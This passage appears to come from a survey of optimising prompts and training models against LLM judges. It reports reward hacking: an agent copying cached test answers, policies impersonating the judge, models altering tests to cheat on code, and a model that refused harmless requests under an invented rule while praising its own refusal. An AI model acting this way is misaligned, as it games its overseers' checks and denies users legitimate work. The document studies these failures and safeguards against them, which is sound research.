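| Deleted rubric | The parser | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The judge no longer returned any ratings |
| Inverted labels | The reference labels | Agreement with the labels rose | The prompt lost correct rules about tax |
| Cached answers | Access to files | 100% of 47 cases passed | The agent passed 68.1% without access |

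Only the first case is judge exploitation in the strict sense. A judge decided whether an agent's explanation of a contract problem meant the same as a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make the agent begin every explanation with a fixed introduction full of those terms.

This case is less clear-cut than it looks from the figures. The judge was already too strict and sometimes failed correct explanations because they lacked an expected phrase. For example, an agent and a reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement but gave different valid reasons, and the judge failed the agent. Some of the explanations that passed after the change may therefore have deserved to pass before it. Precision in finding defects doesn't measure how good the explanations are. The 23.1% and 80.0% figures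 may also come from different sets of explanations, because the compliance suites that used this kind of judge had 9 to 19 cases each, and no number in that range can give both percentages.

In the second case, the optimiser was revising the judge's own prompt to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to the reference ratings. One candidate prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the parser, which extracts ratings from the judge's text, filled in a 3 for each missing one. The original judge had given mostly 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings on average, so the loop promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human check caught the mistake.

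The inverted labels came from a program that converted reviewers' comments into reference labels. If a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the program marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it wasn't. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the agent correctly pointed this out. This counted as a false alarm because the label was wrong, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

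Melcer and colleagues found that wrong labels did no significant harm when they affected only the feedback. In Wahi's loop, the labels also determined the pass rate used to choose which edits to keep. Wahi's prompt also contained specific rules that an edit could delete, whereas Melcer and colleagues' prompts gave mostly general advice.

In the last case, an agent could read files in its working directory, which included saved results from earlier evaluations. It found the expected answer to the current test case in those files and copied it word for word. The judge was right that the answers matched. The same happened on five other suites. Every run with access scored 100%, while scores without access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

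A badly written case exposed the copying. Its reference answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, but the agents with access did. The 32-point difference on the largest of these suites may somewhat overstate the effect of copying, because the clean runs had no file tools. In one such run, four cases timed out because the prompt still told the agent to read a file.

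A better judge would have prevented only the first failure. Fixing the others required a parser that reports missing ratings as errors, a correction to the program that made the labels, and a working directory without the answers. In the last two cases, a judge that followed the reference answers more faithfully would still have scored the wrong result highly.

These examples are good evidence that such failures happen but weak evidence about their size or frequency. They come from one author's field report on private systems built with a single model family, so nobody else can reproduce them. The suites had between 9 and 100 test cases, most had fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. In the smallest suite, one test case changes the pass rate by 11 percentage points. Wahi recorded the failures while doing other work and did not search for them systematically.

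### When the judge's feedback does improve the work

Independent tests have confirmed the gains from other loops. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a model writes proofs for competition problems and revises them in response to a judge's reports. MathArena, an outside group that evaluates models on mathematics, tested the system on a 2025 competition for university students. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, the system scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. The system's score would have ranked third among 434 human participants.

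The judge's task in this system was limited to checking each step of the proof, classifying any problem as a critical error or a gap in the justification, and explaining it without trying to fix it. Another model call could then remove false complaints from the report. The system accepted a proof only if the judge passed it five times. If a judge misses a particular error 20% of the time and each check is independent, all five checks will miss it in only about 3 cases in 10,000. But if the judge never recognises the error, the extra checks don't help. Comparing the system with the model alone doesn't isolate the effect of the reports, because the system also had a separate step for improving the first draft and used far more computation.

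People have also confirmed improvements in less exact work. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review, using language models as both authors and reviewers. Human annotators compared 22 machine-written papers with their revisions and found the revisions effective at fixing the problems the reviewers had raised. But the same kind of reviewer ranked papers poorly. In 15 pairs where it had scored a machine-written paper far above a human-written one, the annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their choices and the machine-written one in 33.3%. A judge can evidently identify faults worth fixing even if its overall score is misleading.

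Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that both selection and judge-guided revision improved answers to medical and scientific questions. This is weaker evidence, because another language model graded the answers against rubrics. If that model shares the judge's preferences, it will score some answers that exploit the judge's errors as improvements.

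The successful loops mostly optimised for things that can be right or wrong, such as a valid step in a proof or a specific fault in a paper. TextGrad's gains on programming problems fit this pattern, because its judge received test results and hidden tests confirmed the gains. Even in the essay experiment, people agreed with the judge about grammar and punctuation. When a loop optimises for an overall impression, the editor has more ways to raise the score without improving the work.

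But a specific complaint helps only if it is correct by the relevant standard. The complaint about the section label was specific, but following it made the table worse. *COBALT* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. When researchers gave recent models incorrect test cases, the models often changed their programs to satisfy the tests instead of defending a correct program. Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, but the right layout for a table depends on its collection's conventions, and a judge that hasn't seen them has to fall back on its own preferences.

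The quality of the first attempt also matters. Kim repeated the table experiment on 100 tables with five other models writing the code and the same judge. The model with the weakest first attempts gained about 0.09, and the judge's choice among its versions was better than a random one. The model with the strongest first attempts lost about 0.06. With so few models this is only a trend, but it makes sense because a poor table has many real faults for the judge to find, while most changes to a nearly perfect one make it worse.

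## Training model weights against a judge's scores

Reinforcement learning against a judge's scores changes the model itself, whereas revising an essay or a table against them can make the text worse but leaves the model unchanged. Selecting the best of 16 answers can make a rare exploit at most 16 times as common. Training has no such limit, so an exploit that appears once in a hundred attempts at the start can become the model's usual reply.

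### From a verdict to a gradient

Reinforcement learning can use a judge's score even though the score can't be differentiated. The model being trained gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, and these probabilities depend smoothly on its weights, so backpropagation can calculate how to change the weights to make a given answer more likely. The judge's score only determines whether the update makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

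Most of the experiments below use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers and the judge scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

change in weights = step size × average of (advantage × gradient of the answer's log-probability)

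Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so correct steps in a rejected answer become less likely along with the mistake. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy. With scores from a reward model, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a set of competition problems.

Suppose the group has eight answers and the judge gives each a 1 or a 0. The advantages depend on how many it accepts:

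| Answers accepted | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| None or all | No update | No update |

On a very hard question, all eight answers may be wrong. If the judge rejects seven honest attempts and accepts one bluff, the bluff gets +2.47. If the judge accepts a bluff on an easy question along with six correct answers, the bluff gets only +0.35.

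A toy example shows the effect on the weights. Let a single weight z control how often the policy bluffs, with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), starting at 10%. The log-probability of a bluff changes at a rate of 1 − P = 0.9 per unit of z, and that of an honest attempt at −0.1. For the hard question, the average in the update is

(2.47 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.35 × 0.1) / 8 ≈ 0.31

The rejected attempts also push z upwards, because making them less likely makes bluffing more likely. With a step size of 1, the bluffing rate rises from 10% to 13%. For the easy question, the same step raises the rate only to 10.4%. Real steps are much smaller, but there are hundreds of them, and each increase gives the judge more bluffs to score.

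A group of answers with equal scores has no effect on training, so ties waste computation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got finer scores by averaging the possible whole-number scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the score is 7.4. They also tried pairwise comparisons, where an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

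### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training against an imperfect score continues for too long. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences and optimised a policy against these smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

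Two formulas fit the gold score well. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the original one:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement erodes. For selection, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reward models that were larger or had more training data led to higher gold scores. A policy five times the size gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

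The fall probably happens because some of the smaller model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from its original behaviour. If the smaller model's score were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimising it would raise the gold score more slowly than the measured one, but would never lower the gold score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in methods that train on preferences without a reward model. However, a policy can instead exploit a judge from the first steps, with no early improvement.

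### Higher acceptance without better answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) describes using GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the relative probability the judge gave to "Yes" and "No". The judges' weights stayed fixed throughout.

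The table shows results for judges from the same model family on 200 held-out problems, at the start and after 150 steps. The last two rows are control runs, in which the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
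| 0.5B | 7B judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 0.5B | True labels | n/a | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | True labels | n/a | 61% → 65% |

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value. That is close to the sampling error, so small real gains remain possible. On a larger test of 500 problems, training with true labels raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so for this policy the lack of improvement was due to the judge's rewards. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even with true labels, so its flat accuracy may only mean that training was too short or the model too weak.

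The wrong answers that passed were mostly ordinary solutions with a mistake in them. The 7B judge accepted one in which Randy, Peter and Quincy draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and every step is right until the last, where the policy adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

With the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on its training samples rose from 51% to 74%. Training draws answers at random from the policy's probabilities, while the held-out test takes the most probable word at each step. After 50 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points for random samples, but by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points for the most probable answers. The policy had mainly learned to produce its usual answer more often. The same thing happened with true labels, so the early rise isn't a sign that the policy was exploiting the judge, nor is it evidence of better mathematics.

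Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to keep more of their ability to reject wrong answers. The 0.5B policy raised the 3B judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 27% to 86%, which removed about 81% of the judge's initial ability to reject them. The 7B judge's acceptance rose from 16% to 47%, a loss of 37%. Over the 12 combinations, this loss had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial accuracy, measured as the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Size did not predict the loss well across model families, however. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the loss was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

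Wang tested whether a judge's own accuracy or its lead over the policy determines how quickly the policy exploits it. Two planned comparisons are evidence against the lead. In one, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet it lost half of its resistance after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. But the study could not formally separate the two explanations for either the speed or the depth of exploitation, because it had only 12 combinations of judge and policy and its measure of the lead included the judge's accuracy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their policies. The judges also gave one-word answers without reasoning first.

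### Which flaw the policy exploits first

In those runs, the policy exploited mistakes it was already making all the time. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that are much rarer, such as bare verdicts, unsupported claims of correctness and text posing as instructions to the grader. Their judges did have the reference answer and were 93 to 99% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but most of the judges accepted some of the worthless ones.

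Exposure is their name for the product of two rates that, as described earlier, identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 runs with exploitation. It gives the number of rewards a flaw earns per training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 3% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 4.6 times per step. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should learn to exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is more likely to miss the second when it appears.

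A stricter test used starting policies with only two planted flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which flaw would be exploited first. The predictions from exposure, recorded before training, were correct in all six runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in four runs, and the flaw's frequency alone in the other two. Exposure also predicts timing fairly well, since doubling it roughly halves the wait before a flaw is exploited. It does not predict what happens after that. In some runs, a second flaw that the judge accepted more often replaced the first.

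On hard problems, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. They exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three, because the less accurate judge accepted the planted flaws less often. Better judges did resist exploitation better on GSM8K, where the exploited answers were of the same kind as those used to measure accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary mistakes seems to protect a judge against more mistakes of that kind, but not against unusual junk.

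Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In the early steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones. GRPO compares each answer with its group, so a flaw gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. One that passes half of the time is well above average on hard problems and below average on easy ones. (The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

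These results depend on the planting, which Lyu and colleagues did by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Worthless answers made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3 to 3.8% in the two-flaw runs. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 kinds, and the three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A developer can therefore use exposure to judge which known flaw is most urgent, but the experiment does not show that a small model would find these flaws by itself.

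The same arithmetic helps explain why Wang's policies needed no planting. At the start, the 0.5B policy got about 76% of its training samples wrong, and the 3B judge accepted about 27% of those wrong answers. With 64 answers per step, the judge accepted roughly 13 wrong answers each step. These answers contained different mistakes, so they don't count as a single flaw, but the policy could earn rewards for wrong answers without discovering anything unusual.

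### Rubrics as rewards

For open questions, such as medical advice, a single score is hard to give consistently. Rubric-based reinforcement learning instead has the judge check each answer against criteria written for that question:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write such rubrics from reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric gives a weight of 1 each to applying the formula and recommending the lower dose, and 0.7 each to explaining the partial dose, showing the calculation before adjusting it, and using the patient's data. Two other criteria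 bring the total weight to 5.3.

An answer that recommends all 780 units can still meet the criteria for the formula and the patient's data, which gives a reward of 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. If a lenient judge also credits the calculation and overlooks the missing adjustment, the reward rises to 0.45. GRPO would reinforce this dangerous answer whenever the other answers in its group scored lower on average.

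Even so, rubrics made training more effective. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
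| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the improvement over a plain score. In the rubric runs in this table, the judge received the full list of criteria and gave one score, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. In the main experiments, the relative gain over a plain score was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded HealthBench, so the HealthBench gain could partly reflect its scoring biases. The smaller gain on GPQA is better evidence, because its multiple-choice questions have known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes a study in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone.

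Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of such a gain is real. They trained a similar Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and had a panel of three newer models check the results. When the judge first credited the policy with meeting a criterion, they counted that credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

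With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, wrongly credited criteria made up 10% of this judge's verdicts on medical questions and 20% on science questions. Those earlier figures are lower because they describe an untrained model's answers, and training increasingly produces answers that the judge gets wrong. With the stronger judge, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The most common error was the one in the bicarbonate example, where a criterion has two parts and the judge gives credit for meeting only one.

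HealthBench showed the same difference. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and listing more facts was an easy way to earn points. Human raters have not repeated this comparison, so the panel may be too harsh on long answers, but the loss of factual correctness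 is probably not just a matter of taste.

In real judges, many biases act at once. Wang and colleagues, the group that split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, built an environment called CHERRL to study one bias at a time. It adds 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two sets of tasks, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The final column gives scores on HealthBench for medical training and on IFBench for training in following instructions:

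| Training | Feature that earned a bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None (original model: 42.8) | n/a | 47.4 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | None (original model: 31.7) | n/a | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
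| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |

The policy did not exploit the bonus for a fixed format in medical training or the one for blessing phrases in instruction training, perhaps because these features are rare there. Each of the six biases it did exploit lowered the policy's benchmark score by at least 3 points compared with unbiased training, but two of the medical runs still scored slightly higher than the original model. A policy can therefore exploit a judge and still improve its benchmark score.

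The more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the earlier the model began to exploit it. In the first 60 steps, the odds of finding self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so training on quality initially discouraged it. For the other exploited features, the odds were roughly equal. Within each set of tasks, the order in which exploitation began exactly matched the ranking by these relative odds, though each set had only three runs. A late start did not limit the damage, since exploitation of self-praise began last and led to the lowest final score in both sets.

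CHERRL's bonus is large and perfectly consistent, so real biases may take longer to exploit. Its unbiased score also comes from a language model. CHERRL is best suited to comparing biases and testing methods that detect when exploitation begins.

### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons before giving its score might be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They then trained policies against these judges on general requests.

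Plain judges failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Adding rubrics written by the gold judge did not prevent the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising until the end of training.

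An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked, although its results looked successful until the researchers read the outputs. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added an assessment praising the refusal. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this strategy, and the gold judge still accepted it after several attempts to warn against it in the judge's instructions.

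The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above the much stronger o4-mini at 79.8%. The reasoning judges had probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only on the gold judge's scores, not its reasoning, led to the usual rise and fall in scores.

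Standard tests of the judges did not reveal any of this. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the gold judge was 0.88 for the plain 14B judge and 0.86 for the 4B reasoning judge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, likewise warn that accuracy on a fixed test may not match a reward model's performance in reinforcement learning. A fixed test doesn't include the new answers that the policy writes during training.

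## Safeguards and when to stop optimising

A fixed test can't cover the answers that optimisation will later produce, so a loop also needs safeguards that work while it runs. Most safeguards address only one kind of error. For example, blocking access to files stops an agent from copying answers but doesn't make the judge stricter.

### Noise and groups of judges

The best-tested remedies for noise alone are larger selection sets, acceptance tests and a separate audit set. A group of judges also reduces noise, and it can reduce bias if the judges make different mistakes.

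Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalents may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes look like mistakes shared by all four.

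In another test, a small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and judges scored the solutions so that one could be chosen for each problem. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a single judge, which is a small gain for five times as much judging. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 37% of the problems. More complicated ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest one, did no better than the average.

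Disagreement between judges can warn of errors, but only those the judges don't share. If five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two.

### Why a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes

Models from the same family usually share much of their training data and design, so a second judge from that family is likely to have some of the same preferences as the first. Awuni and colleagues found such a shared preference even when no judge saw its own answers. It is less clear how much a judge from another family helps under optimisation. Afrin and Shihab's results can't settle this because each of their two-judge groups came from a single family.

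Judges from different companies can also make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used one Claude and one GPT model as judges. They agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled some runs, mostly difficult ones. The two judges agreed on 23 of these, and the human label differed from their verdict in five. The error rate on ordinary runs is probably lower.

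Training can exploit these shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator did, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on GSM8K fell. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a doubt shared by the judges can make the trained model refuse, and that using a jury does not prevent this. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many strong judges pass an empty opening such as "Solution", even when they have a reference answer. Majority voting did not reliably stop this crude exploit either, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially.

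### Leaked answers and impossible cases

Running each evaluation in isolation, without access to files or saved results, is the direct way to prevent copying. Isolation can break prompts that rely on tools, which caused the timeouts in four of Wahi's contract cases. The prompts in those cases told the agent to read files. Adding a line below that instruction telling the agent not to read them fixed two of the cases. Moving the new line above the instruction and stating that it took priority fixed the other two.

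Isolation blocks only the routes the developer knows about. To detect others, Wahi adds an impossible case to each test suite, with a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. The full-stop case described earlier was an accidental example in a suite of 47, so an honest agent could pass at most 46, and a score of 47 showed that something was wrong.

An impossible case takes almost no effort to add, since someone only has to write it once. A pass on it should count as a warning rather than proof of cheating, because a badly designed case or a fault in the scoring program could also produce one. The case should be excluded from the reported quality score. It can miss an agent that copies only some answers, and it can't detect a prompt that exploits the judge's preferences without access to any answers.

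### PROCTOR

Wahi's system for optimising prompts, PROCTOR, combines these measures with a strict division of work:

1. A critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not write any prompt text.
2. An editor drafts a small change based on the diagnosis.
3. A program rejects the change if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five for an approved restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format.
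4. A language model called the Teacher grades the text of the change, for instance on whether a new rule would hold for other cases.
5. An orchestrator, the only component with tools, applies the change and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate falls, it restores the old prompt.

The Teacher cannot override the program in step 3. The critic, editor and Teacher have no file access and start each iteration with no memory of the last one. They also never see the held-out cases, which the orchestrator sets aside once at the start. The orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on these cases, so details of individual failures can't influence the next edit.

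The Teacher also checks for copied text, such as ten consecutive words from a training case. It may still accept a specific rule if the rule would be right even if every test case were replaced. For example, a limit on contract length is legitimate if it comes from a published standard, but not if the editor inferred it from three failed cases.

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty iterations:

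| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher shouldn't have the final say, because it had approved all six changes in the first row, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples are partly due to inconsistent rules, because the editor's instructions allowed three examples and the program allowed one. The placeholder probably shouldn't count, because by Wahi's account the automatic gate promoted that prompt instead of rejecting it. The total doesn't show how many harmful changes got through.

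Only one suite was large enough for a meaningful held-out test, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. Optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi treats this as evidence that the improvement generalises, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. If no other held-out results changed, both changes would be improvements by chance 25% of the time. The same kind of judge scored both groups, so a change that exploited the judge's biases could have raised both pass rates.

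The extra roles add little to the total token use. In that run, the critic, editor and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens between them, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

Several judge biases remain unsolved. PROCTOR has no mechanical remedy for a judge that ranks a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal contract term, or for one that fails a correct explanation because of its wording. Capping scores for known defects may make judges less lenient towards tidy but faulty code, but Wahi has not measured the effect in PROCTOR. The Teacher has the same weaknesses as other judges. After a rejection, the editor gets up to three attempts with the Teacher's objections available to it, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher without improving the change.

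### Limiting drift in weight training

When a judge's score trains a model's weights, nobody can read the change as they can read an edited prompt. A common safeguard is to penalise drift from the starting model:

training reward = judge's score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if the judge's score and true quality both run from 0 to 1, the average gap between them can change by at most 2 × √(KL / 2). This limit is 0.2 at a KL divergence of 0.02 and rises to 1.92 at 1.84, the most that best-of-16 selection can reach. The gap can never change by more than 2, so the guarantee is useful only if the model barely changes. Like a cap on the number of sampled answers, the penalty also offers little protection against an exploit that is already common. Limiting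 the number of edits to a prompt is roughly equivalent to the penalty, but it gives no such guarantee.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared this penalty with other safeguards. They trained models against reward models. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another measured how often it cheats on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

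| Safeguard | Gives in to the user (%) | Helpfulness score | Cheats on code (%) | Passes held-out code tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Training without a safeguard | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Drift penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

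The drift penalty and the group of reward models both reduced exploitation, but also reduced the real benefit of training. Adversarial auditing reduced exploitation with little of this loss.

Auditing has two stages. First, one model learns to get high rewards by exploiting the reward model, while a small classifier, the auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Then the policy trains on a modified reward:

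training reward = original reward × (auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine)^γ

In one comparison, genuine answers and exploits averaged almost the same reward (0.91 and 0.89), but the auditor's confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a typical genuine answer keeps a reward of 0.72 and a typical exploit keeps 0.04. The auditor wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5 to 9% of exploits.

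The trained model still cheated on code almost five times as often as the starting model. An auditor also needs training on relevant exploits, since one trained on answers that give in to the user was only slightly better than chance at recognising code cheating (0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The method reads internal activations, so it won't work with a commercial judge that returns only text. The developer also has to train two extra models before the main training starts.

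### Training a critic to argue against the answer

A judge that misses mistakes may do better if another model points them out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to play two roles, a solver that answers a mathematics problem and a critic that argues against the answer. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It read both sides and voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

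Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers. Debate helped more later in training. Without the critic, the judge's reliability steadily declined and accuracy fell, but with the critic both held up for much longer. The solver trained without the critic had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver didn't learn to do this in the debate runs.

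Debate was slower because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Debate also gave the policy a new way to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every case. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy.

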